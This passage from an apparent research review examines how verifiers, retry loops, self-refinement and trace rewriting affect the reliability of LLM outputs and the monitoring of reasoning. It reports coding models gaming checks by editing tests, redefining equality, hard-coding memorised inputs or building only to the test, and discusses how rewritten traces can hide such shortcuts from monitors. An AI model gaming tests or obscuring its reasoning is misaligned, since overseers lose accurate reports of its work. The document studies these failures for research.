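The simplest loop samples solutions until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this loop on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with few tests each. It used the original tests as the verifier and counted a passing solution as a false pass if it failed HumanEval+ or MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to the same exercises. In one false pass, a model's solution to an exercise that asks for the positive numbers in a list converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

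Extra attempts can't remove such errors. As before, r is the fraction of attempts that are correct and c is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one. If f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

cr / (cr + f(1−r)).

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that if a program draws N solutions and picks one at random from those that pass, its chance of success is the chance that at least one passes multiplied by the share of passing solutions that are correct. More attempts make it nearly certain that at least one passes, but they don't change the share of passing solutions that are correct.

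Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had a larger share of false passes among their accepted solutions, and that the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some models' accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however many times they were sampled. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ exercises they analysed, more than a tenth of the accepted solutions were wrong.

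The formula partly explains why weaker models do worse. When r is small, most attempts are wrong, so many wrong ones pass even when f is low. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result from Bayes' theorem while holding f fixed. But Iyengar found that f rose with ability across 17 models on HumanEval+, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

This is compatible with the 2024 result, because f is the share of wrong solutions that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. If Vicuna-7B solved 10% of exercises and GPT-4o solved 90%, about 12% of Vicuna's accepted solutions and 3% of GPT-4o's would be wrong. The stronger model makes far fewer mistakes, but each mistake is more likely to pass, presumably because it is closer to a correct solution. A developer who switches to a stronger model therefore can't assume that the verifier's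 error rate will stay the same.

### Why later attempts are less reliable

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong answer does harm. They scored a correct solution as 1, gave a false pass a fixed penalty, and scored zero if nothing passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they treated computing as free. With a large enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the exercise. The best limit was often below ten, although for some models, such as Code Llama, it was much higher when the penalty was small.

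Later attempts are more likely to be wrong because the language model succeeds on most easy exercises within a few attempts, leaving mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two types of exercise, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. They treat 58% of exercises as easy, with an 87% chance that an attempt is correct, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. In their model, the tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones.

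With these values, 16% of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The figure approaches 63% as the easy exercises run out. If accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. The retry count is therefore evidence about the accepted answer as well as about the agent's behaviour. A user who receives only the passing solution cannot tell whether it was accepted on the first attempt or the third.

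The low limit depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Iyengar counts a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, so more attempts at a given task never hurt, though the chance of success levels off at a ceiling set by the verifier. The 2024 experiments also used short exercises, human-written tests and models that are now old, and they did not let the model learn from its failures.

A developer might try to catch more wrong answers by asking several language models to judge each solution, but the models often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and found that a third of them had been accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change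 cut that share by a quarter. Developers therefore have to measure whether extra judges help on each kind of task.

Changing how a judge works may help more than adding judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that judges without a reference answer reward plausibility. Making the judge commit to its own answer before scoring the candidate cut its false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%.

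### Coding agents on longer tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between visible and hidden tests on much larger programs. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, while a hidden test might join them, group the rows and filter the result in one query.

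Nearly all agents came close to passing every visible test, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search strategies. Weaker models had larger gaps, which agrees with the 2024 result. The worst gaps grew with program size, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

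More search did not reliably close the gap. In several settings the worst cases got worse, because later steps added fixes for particular tests without improving the features' shared design. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving the goal it stands for. That label is too broad, because a program whose features fail to work together may just be unfinished. It does fit one agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which looked up memorised test inputs.

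Tests that an agent writes for itself provide even weaker evidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents developed features over several stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-written test also passed the hidden tests. When agents were compared on the same stage of the same task, those whose last self-test had passed succeeded 52.9% of the time, only 5 percentage points more often than those whose last self-test had failed (47.9%).

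An agent can score well on tests without building what the user asked for. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to write a software library and could consult the tests as they worked. They put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program, and left the library unused or didn't write it at all.

### What feedback adds to retrying

Many coding systems show the model what went wrong instead of discarding the failed attempt and resampling. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of repair loop on 449 real software issues. One system wrote a fix from the issue description, and another wrote a test from the same description. If the fix failed the test, a model saw the test and the error logs and revised the fix or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran hidden tests from the real solution.

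With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 initial fixes passed the generated test, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The repair loop got 22 more fixes to pass the generated test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%. The loop also broke two fixes that had been correct. With GPT-4o, the failure rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

The samples are small, but they suggest that much of the high failure rate comes from the selection of hard issues rather than from the model learning to fit the test it saw. The loop received only issues on which the first fix had failed, and these were probably harder, like the issues that reach later attempts in resampling. When the researchers withheld the test and the extra information and told Claude only whether its fix had passed, 8 of 14 newly accepted fixes still failed the hidden tests.

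In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and instructed models to follow the specification. Every pass was therefore a violation, as in the previous section's hypothetical task, where every accepted run contained a shortcut. Some models edited the tests. Others redefined equality so that any comparison returned true, or wrote code that counted how many times it had been called and gave different answers to the same input.

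Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the models' average pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. The researchers suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. Part of the increase could come from the extra attempts themselves, since a model that is equally likely to cheat on every attempt is more likely to succeed at it in ten submissions than in one.

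Letting models flag a task for human attention and stop made a much larger difference. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A scaffold that accepts only a passing result gives the model no way to report that the check is wrong. Adding a way to do so only slightly reduced performance on the ordinary tasks.

Wrong feedback can also make a model less accurate without any obvious trick. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems and let models revise their code over several turns. All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate. Claude's accuracy kept falling from turn to turn, though it kept improving on the same kind of problem with correct tests.

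Hard-coding was rare in most of the models. More often, the model decided it had misunderstood the problem and then solved a different one, which accounted for 40% to 70% of the errors in most cases. GPT-5 assigned these labels, and it agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples they had sorted by hand. A monitor that looks for admissions would have difficulty catching this kind of error, because a model that has adopted a wrong reading of the problem has no shortcut to admit, and its trace may describe that reading quite accurately.

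### When a language model is both author and judge

Tests give the same verdict on the same code, but a language model acting as the verifier may not. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied a loop with this kind of verifier in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, a judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and an author then rewrote it. The same model played both roles under different instructions, GPT-3.5 in some runs and GPT-4 in others. Both roles had a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

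The researchers hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities, who scored the essays with the same rubric. Three annotators graded each essay, and none of them graded two versions of the same essay. A second copy of the model also graded each essay. This "offline" judge was given none of the earlier conversation and had no influence on the rewriting.

The GPT-3.5 judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over successive rewrites, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell for the last version. Both sets of scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation. The model's weights did not change during the loop, so the feedback in the conversation was enough for the author model to produce essays that the judge rated higher than people did.

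The offline judge used the same model and rubric, yet its scores stayed close to the human ones, so a general bias of GPT-3.5 towards its own writing can't explain the gap. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The gap was clear when author and judge both saw one round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

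GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its human scores rose in later rounds. This is limited evidence that stronger models are safer, because the study covers two old models and one task on which opinions differ. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to designing agent loops, cites the study in support of separating the maker from the checker. The study supports giving the maker and checker different histories, but it did not test using a different model for each.

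The offline judge's good result is also limited, because the author never received the judge's feedback and so couldn't use it to revise the essays. A fresh judge would lose this advantage if it could send the text back for rewriting.

### Checking the argument with logic

VeriCoT replaces most of the judge's discretion with formal logic. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, designed it to check chains of thought outside mathematics and code. It uses Z3, a solver that can determine whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, and processes one reasoning step at a time:

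1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If the existing vocabulary lacks a term, the model defines it and tries again, up to three times. A step that still has no translation is "untranslatable".
2. Z3 checks whether the formulas accepted so far rule out the new one. If they do, the step is a "contradiction".
3. Z3 checks whether the accepted formulas entail the new one, which means that they can't all be true while it is false. If they do, the step passes.
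4. If the step is possible but doesn't follow, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and drops any that conflict with the accepted formulas. If the step still doesn't follow, it is "ungrounded".

A language model can also check whether each premise is supported by the source or acceptable as common sense. The trace passes only if every step passes.

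In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document grants a benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The trace includes the claim that Charlie is at most 18, which follows from his birth year only after VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. With that premise and the rule from the document, Z3 confirms that Charlie qualifies. A trace that ended with "Charlie does not qualify" would contradict the earlier steps.

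Feng and colleagues write that "Charlie is at most 15" would also count as a contradiction, but by the paper's own definitions the step would be ungrounded unless VeriCoT found a further premise that set a lower limit. The added premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which a 15-year-old satisfies.

When a trace fails, the model receives its original steps, the formulas, the premises and the errors. It then writes a revised chain of thought, which goes through the same checks. Feng and colleagues ran this procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter (logic puzzles built from facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (tax-law questions). The table gives the results before and after revision, without the optional judge. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

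| Dataset | Traces that pass | Correct answers among passing traces | Correct answers overall | Questions with a passing trace and a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 94.1% → 90.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% | 2.7% → 6.0% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 81.4% → 82.0% | 4.0% → 4.6% |
| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 87.0% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 81.4% | 2.0% → 3.6% |

Before revision, answers with a passing trace were correct more often than answers overall. Revision raised the pass rate by 8 to 15 percentage points but changed overall accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction.

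On ProofWriter, passing the check also became a weaker sign of a correct answer. About 78% of the traces that passed only after revision had a correct answer, compared with 94% of those that passed at once. A reader who sees only the final trace can't distinguish the two groups. The share of questions with a passing trace and a wrong answer more than doubled, although it remained small.

Valid logic can lead to a wrong answer if a premise is false or if a formula misstates the sentence it translates. Feng and colleagues acknowledge both risks, because language models translate the sentences and propose the premises. Without these premises, the pass rate before revision was 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA, so nearly every accepted argument relied on statements that VeriCoT had added. In the Charlie example, the premise supporting the first step is identical to the step,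 so the solver's check adds nothing there, and the only safeguard is whether the question contains that fact.

### Whether the accepted argument produced the answer

Hidden tests measure whether code works, human graders judge the quality of an essay, and VeriCoT checks whether an argument is logically consistent. None of them compares the accepted trace with the way the model reached its answer. HumanEval+ tests run only the code, so the same code would get the same score whatever the model had written in its reasoning.

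VeriCoT checks the reasoning itself, but a valid argument can differ from the one that produced the answer. Suppose the model answers that Charlie qualifies, relying on the fact that questions about children and benefits usually have that answer. Its first trace contains an ungrounded step, so it revises the trace to cite the birth year and the age limit. Z3 then accepts every step. The revised argument is sound and the answer is right, but the model may not have used the birth year to choose its original answer.

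Revision makes this possibility more serious, because the model can see its first conclusion and look for better support for it. VeriCoT still lets the answer change, unlike the procedures in the next section, which write a trace to fit a fixed answer. Accuracy stayed nearly constant, but we can't tell from this how often answers changed, since corrections and new mistakes could cancel out.

An experimenter could test this by changing a number in the question, as Hegde did with the price of an egg. If the question gave Charlie's birth year as 2000, he would be too old. If the model still answered that he qualifies when asked again without the revised trace, the age calculation in that trace would be a poor description of how the model had decided.

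## Experiments with traces edited or written after the answer

In reverse chain-of-thought generation, a model receives a finished answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. Developers use this method to make training data because they often have good answers to questions but no reasoning steps. As with after-the-fact rewriting, the trace played no part in producing the answer.

### Reasoning written for a known answer

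Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the known answer shapes such a trace. They call this influence anchoring and define three measures of it:

- **Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace. It ignores words that were already in the question and gives rare words more weight.
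- **Trajectory anchoring** is the average drop in the model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace when it can see the answer. If the average is 1.2 bits without the answer and 0.9 bits with it, the raw score is 0.3 bits.
- **Probabilistic anchoring** is how much easier the trace makes it to predict the answer. If the answer carries 2 bits of surprise per token given the question alone, and 0.5 bits given the question and the trace, the raw score is 75%.

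Even a sound derivation should make its answer easier to predict, so a high score on the last measure isn't a fault in itself. Peng and colleagues therefore calibrated the scores with reference texts. They set the low end of the scale with a trace the model wrote without seeing the answer, and the high end with the answer itself, pasted in place of a trace.

Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, questions from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, along with answers prepared by a larger model. The neutral prompt asked only for reasoning that connected the question to the answer. Another prompt told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, and a harsher version added threats. The last row of the table shows their remedy, in which the model writes an outline first.

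| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Traces that resemble reasoning without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Telling the model to hide the answer barely changed the wording of the trace, but trajectory anchoring rose by 5 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid writing it, much as people told not to think of a white bear find it hard not to. The scores fit this explanation but don't test it, because they come from the model's output probabilities, not its internal activations.

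A scaffold gives a similar instruction when it asks a rewriter to remove every mention of hard-coding. The new wording may look cleaner but depend even more on the hard-coding it avoids mentioning. The comparison is loose, though, because Peng and colleagues' model was hiding good answers rather than misconduct.

The model first outlines the steps under labels such as "plan", "inference", "evaluation" and "backtrack", describing each one without its result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). It then writes the full trace from the outline. Using an outline lowered all three scores. Models sometimes skipped labels or revealed the answer in the outline, so Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to follow the format. Two language-model judges saw the question, the answer and the trace, and rated how much the answer seemed to drive the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 rated the fine-tuned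 version 2.70 and the neutral prompt 3.56, while GPT-5.4 rated them 3.04 and 4.48. The outline prompt without fine-tuning improved the ratings only slightly.

The model can see the answer while it writes both the outline and the trace. Peng and colleagues call traces with low trajectory and probabilistic scores "authentic reasoning", but none of the traces written for a known answer produced that answer. The scores show only that more of these traces resemble reasoning that could have produced it. This resemblance is useful in training data, since a student model has to reason without the answer. But the remedy also makes it harder for a reader to tell whether a released trace was written before or after its answer.

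### Editing a trace partway through

When a scaffold edits a trace before the model has finished, the edited text can still influence the answer. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They cut each correct trace at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, altered the text before the cut, and had the same model continue from there.

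Two of the seven alterations were benign. A different model either wrote a single correct step or paraphrased the whole trace up to the cut. The researchers compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that they kept the meaning. The other five alterations inserted random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia passage, a faulty step, a false mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought.

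The researchers sampled eight continuations from each altered trace and counted the answer as surviving if at least five were correct. For most models, the answer survived close to 100% of the time under every alteration. It survived less often after early edits than after late ones, and the drop was largest for small models. In a further test with edits at the 30% point, the answer survived in 65.3% of cases for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 94.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 99.3% for QwQ-32B. The edit may not have caused all of these losses, because a small model that solved a problem once may fail on a second attempt.

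On the mathematics problems, paraphrasing lowered survival more consistently than any other alteration, including the false facts, although survival was still high. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of doubt. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences questioned the preceding reasoning, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The models continued in this more confident style, with such doubts in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. Seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less than in their original traces, but the other two wrote more than three times as much.

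To test this explanation, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each alteration on the logic problems. Adding it raised survival by 3.0 percentage points after a paraphrase at the 10% point and by 0.2 points after one at the 90% point. These results give the explanation modest support, since adding "Wait" after an early switch to an unrelated topic raised survival by 20.5 points.

A paraphrase can therefore keep every step and still change what the model does next. If the scaffold paraphrases a trace after the model has answered, the edit can't affect that answer, but it still hides where the model was unsure.

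### What an unchanged answer means

When a trace is rewritten after the fact, the scaffold keeps the answer fixed, so the unchanged answer can't be used to judge the edit. When a model continues from an edited trace, an unchanged answer is evidence, but it is ambiguous because the edit may have kept everything the model needed, or the model may not have needed the trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, advises treating a trace as weak evidence about the underlying computation if changing it rarely changes the answer.

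An experiment by von Recum and colleagues suggests that the early part of a trace often matters little. They altered traces at the 30% point and had a different model continue. When QwQ-32B continued traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it still reached the original answer in 97.1% of cases. When the small model continued QwQ-32B's traces, it did so in 67.1%, barely more than the 65.3% it achieved with its own. The outcome depended mostly on which model finished the trace, presumably because a strong model can solve the problem again from the question.

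An answer can also stay the same because the model corrects the edit. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. In that case, the answer may have depended heavily on the reasoning written after the edit.

In one case from *Project Ariadne* (2026), the researchers forced an agent to accept a premise that denied human-caused climate change, and its final answer was nearly identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.97. The paper concludes that the agent used its reasoning only to justify an answer it already knew. That may be right, but the paper overlooks the possibility that the agent rejected the premise in a later step. The similarity score can't distinguish between the two explanations because it compares only the final answers.

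A tester can learn more by making both a harmless and a harmful edit and reading what the agent writes next. Suppose the coding agent wrote that 2024 is a leap year. The tester paraphrases that sentence in one copy of the run and changes it to "2024 is not a leap year" in another. If the agent's function returns 366 in both copies and the agent never mentions the contradiction, the sentence probably had little influence. If the agent writes "Wait, 2024 is divisible by 4", it has read the false sentence and corrected it.

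### Answers chosen before the reasoning starts

A model may have already settled on its answer before it writes even the original trace. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such cases in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether social behaviour was acceptable and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

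The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They used this direction to predict the model's answers to new questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored at least 0.988 for anachronisms and 0.993 for social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic.

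Written reasoning also helped most on logic, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, but it made almost no difference on anachronisms. This fits Korbak and colleagues' point about necessity, because models seem more likely to work out the answer in the text when they can't work it out beforehand.

A model can still change an answer that was predictable early. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead inserted a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, more than half of the anachronism answers changed in every model. On the anachronism task, whether a trace passes Jia and colleagues' test of necessity therefore depends on which change the tester makes.

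Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along the "yes" or "no" direction while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than pushes of the same size in unrelated directions. Sometimes the model stated a false premise that supported its new answer. On one sports question it wrote that Lionel Messi, the footballer, is a basketball player. In other cases its premises were true but its answer didn't follow from them.

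The pushes continued while the model wrote its final answer, so some may have changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier commitment. The evidence for reasoning models is also limited. Cox and colleagues tested only one, and they could partly predict its answer in advance but rarely change it.

A logical verifier would reject an answer that doesn't follow from its premises, but it could accept the argument about Messi if it couldn't check the facts. A model that revises its reasoning to satisfy such a verifier may therefore fill a visible gap in its logic with a false premise. If the original trace was only a justification, it contained less of the real computation for a rewrite to remove. But the rewrite can still remove the gap, which may have been the reader's best clue that the answer came first.

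### Correct answers with invalid traces

Even when a model has no early answer to justify, its trace may contain steps that don't support a correct result. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied this with iGSM, a collection of synthetic school mathematics problems. The quantities each step should use are known, so a program can check a trace exactly. The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

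At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. Of those 750 traces, 384 had no errors of form or arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. A verifier that checked only the trace would therefore have accepted an invalid derivation for about 16% of the correct answers at 23 operations.

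One of the paper's examples shows how such an error can leave the answer intact. The problem asks for the number of organs in a salt marsh. Each marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a marsh, so 21. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. A correct trace adds 21 glands to 18 ilea and gets 16 organs per manatee, then multiplies by 21 manatees and gets 14. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands reaches the same answer, because both numbers are 21.

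The traces use letters for quantities, so a rewriter could repair this one by changing a single letter. The repaired trace would validly derive the correct answer but hide the model's mistake. If each manatee had 6 glands, the correct answer would be 21, but the mistaken method would still give 14. Hiding the mistake doesn't matter to a user who needs only the answer to the original problem, but it removes a warning for anyone who plans to rely on the model for similar problems.

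A rewriter with more evidence could instead expose the mistake. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the rewriter receives the model's original reasoning and its answer to a changed version of the question. The new reasoning must keep the original answer and also be consistent with the answer to the changed question. If the model still answered 14 when the question was changed to say 6 glands, a rewriter could meet both conditions by stating that the model had added the number of manatees. The data-processing limit on rewriting doesn't prevent this gain, because the rewriter has seen more than the question and the trace. The method makes training examples, but a scaffold could use the same idea for released traces if it also asked the model a changed question.

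An invalid trace can still help the model. Puduppully and colleagues trained some models on traces in which the first 30% of the sentences had been scrambled into a block of words. These models solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for models trained without traces, yet none of their traces passed the check. So a scaffold that rejects invalid reasoning may reject text the model was using. Puduppully and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness or the accuracy of any monitor, and they warn against applying results from such small models directly to frontier systems.

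### Rewriting that prevents imitation

Some developers rewrite traces to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Detailed reasoning is especially useful training material for this. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tried to make traces useless for distillation while keeping them useful to customers.

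In their most effective method, a large language model follows an instruction to rewrite the teacher's response, including its reasoning and final answer. The final answer must be correct, and the text must stay coherent and keep its meaning. The researchers used an automatic loop to find a good instruction. A language model proposed several candidates, the researchers measured how much each one harmed a set of test students, and the model used those scores to propose better ones.

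The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original traces. Accuracy fell below 20% on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. When the researchers had another program paraphrase the rewritten traces before training, accuracy fell further.

Teacher accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The method therefore requires the answer to be correct but allows it to differ from the teacher's original. When the rewriter corrects an answer, the released trace can't describe how the teacher reached it, because the teacher reached a different one.

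The researchers also used rewriting to add a watermark, a hidden association between a trigger and a target phrase, to 10% of the traces. In 100 trials with five test questions each, they detected it every time in one student model with 8 billion parameters and had no false alarms with an untrained copy. A rewritten trace can therefore carry a signal that a customer has no reason to look for.

These results show that a text can keep its answer and apparent meaning while a student learns much less from it, but they don't show that a monitor would also get less information from it. Training can depend on small regularities in wording and order that a person reading for meaning would skip. A monitor looking for a plain admission of hard-coding might do just as well with the rewritten trace if the admission was still there.

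### Removing hesitation and backtracking

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes PART, a method meant to protect against distillation without taking information away from human readers. PART turns self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" into plain statements and moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supports them. The final answer stays the same, and a small model with 1.5 billion parameters can do the rewriting.

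PART weakened student models less than Ma and colleagues' method did, though the two studies used different models and tests. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 46.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after training on PART's traces, compared with 54.2% after training on the original traces.

Under a fairly loose matching rule, 91% of the original passages had a counterpart in the PART version, compared with 18% in a summary. In a survey of 31 people, most judged PART's traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries.

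Ding and colleagues also compared the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity to the original was 0.950 for PART and 0.889 for the summaries. The summaries' score is surprisingly high given that they left out most of the original passages, so losing a single sentence about hard-coding would hardly lower a text's score. The survey had a similar weakness, because readers judged which text seemed more informative and weren't tested on whether they could find a particular fault.

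Ding and colleagues say that self-talk contains little information relevant to reasoning. The paraphrasing experiment gives a reason to question this, since models that lost their expressions of doubt also became less accurate. "Wait" can mark where a model changed its mind, and knowing what the model was about to do before that may be useful for monitoring. PART also moves conclusions ahead of the reasons for them. In an original trace, a conclusion that appears before any reasons may suggest that the model settled on it early, but a reader can't infer this from a trace that PART has rewritten.

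*MiraMind* removed much more, cutting all visible backtracking. The rewritten traces came from a verifier-guided search on questions that a base model had answered wrongly. The paper argues that visible self-correction and heavy hedging can make a mental health judgement less clear.

The rewriting did make the text tidier. The model trained on the rewritten traces used an average of 5.0 steps, and 1.5% of its steps contradicted something earlier, compared with 10.0 steps and 3.8% for a version trained without the rewriting. But fewer contradictions in the text may mean either that the model had fewer conflicting thoughts or that it had learned not to write them down. *MiraMind* cautions that its scores don't establish that a trace is faithful to the hidden computation.

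Developers have good reason to want something more readable than a raw trace. *ReTrace* (2025) tested two visual layouts that organise a long trace into phases. Readers described the model's strategy better with either layout than with the raw text (median score 1.5 versus 1.0). Their median error in estimating how much of the reasoning was spent checking work also fell, from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3. The groups were small, with no more than 14 people in most comparisons. Readers could open the original steps in every layout, so they gained an overview and could still see the model's hesitation and backtracking.

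### The missing before-and-after test

A short literature search found no study that ran the same monitor on the same runs before and after their traces were rewritten repeatedly until they passed a verifier. The effect of such rewriting on monitoring can so far only be inferred from studies of hidden answers, lost expressions of doubt and failed distillation, none of which measured how often a monitor caught misbehaviour.

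Li and colleagues propose a reporting standard that would make such gaps easier to see. Researchers would give separate evidence on whether the trace is visible, whether it reflects the model's internal computation, whether they have isolated a compact mechanism behind the answer, and whether a monitor detects the behaviour. A high similarity score between two versions of a trace would not count as evidence that a monitor detects the behaviour.

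Existing repair loops, such as VeryTrace by Zhong and colleagues, don't automatically provide the comparison, because the answer can change along with the trace. If a monitor caught fewer faults after the last round, the model may have behaved better, or its reasoning may have become less revealing. An experiment on after-the-fact rewriting would have to keep the agent's actions fixed and change only the text.

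*A False Average* (2026) has a check that suits part of this work. A language-model judge compares an agent's reasoning with the exact commands the agent ran and the outputs it saw, and looks for any action or result that this record doesn't support. If a rewriter changed the coding agent's sentence to "I tested several leap years" when the agent had run no such test, the judge should flag the new trace but not the original.

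The check would not detect an omission, because a trace that never mentions the fixed value contradicts nothing in the record. To measure how much information such omissions remove, researchers would need runs with known shortcuts and a monitor that looks for them, first in the trace alone and then in the trace and code together. They would also need rewrites from a model that had no check to pass. If the monitor missed more shortcuts in the checked rewrites than in the unchecked ones, the difference would come from the pressure to pass the check, not just from paraphrasing.

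## Experiments that train models to produce acceptable reasoning

Training experiments come close to that missing comparison. Researchers train two copies of a model on tasks where a program can detect shortcuts. One copy is penalized for reasoning that a monitor flags, and the other is not. The researchers count how many shortcuts the monitor misses in each copy. Because the penalty changes the model's weights and a scaffold does not, only some of the results apply to retry loops and rewriters.

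### How a penalty becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the weights makes the better attempts more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each attempt with others at the same task. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. This includes the tokens of the reasoning, even when the reward depends only on the answer.

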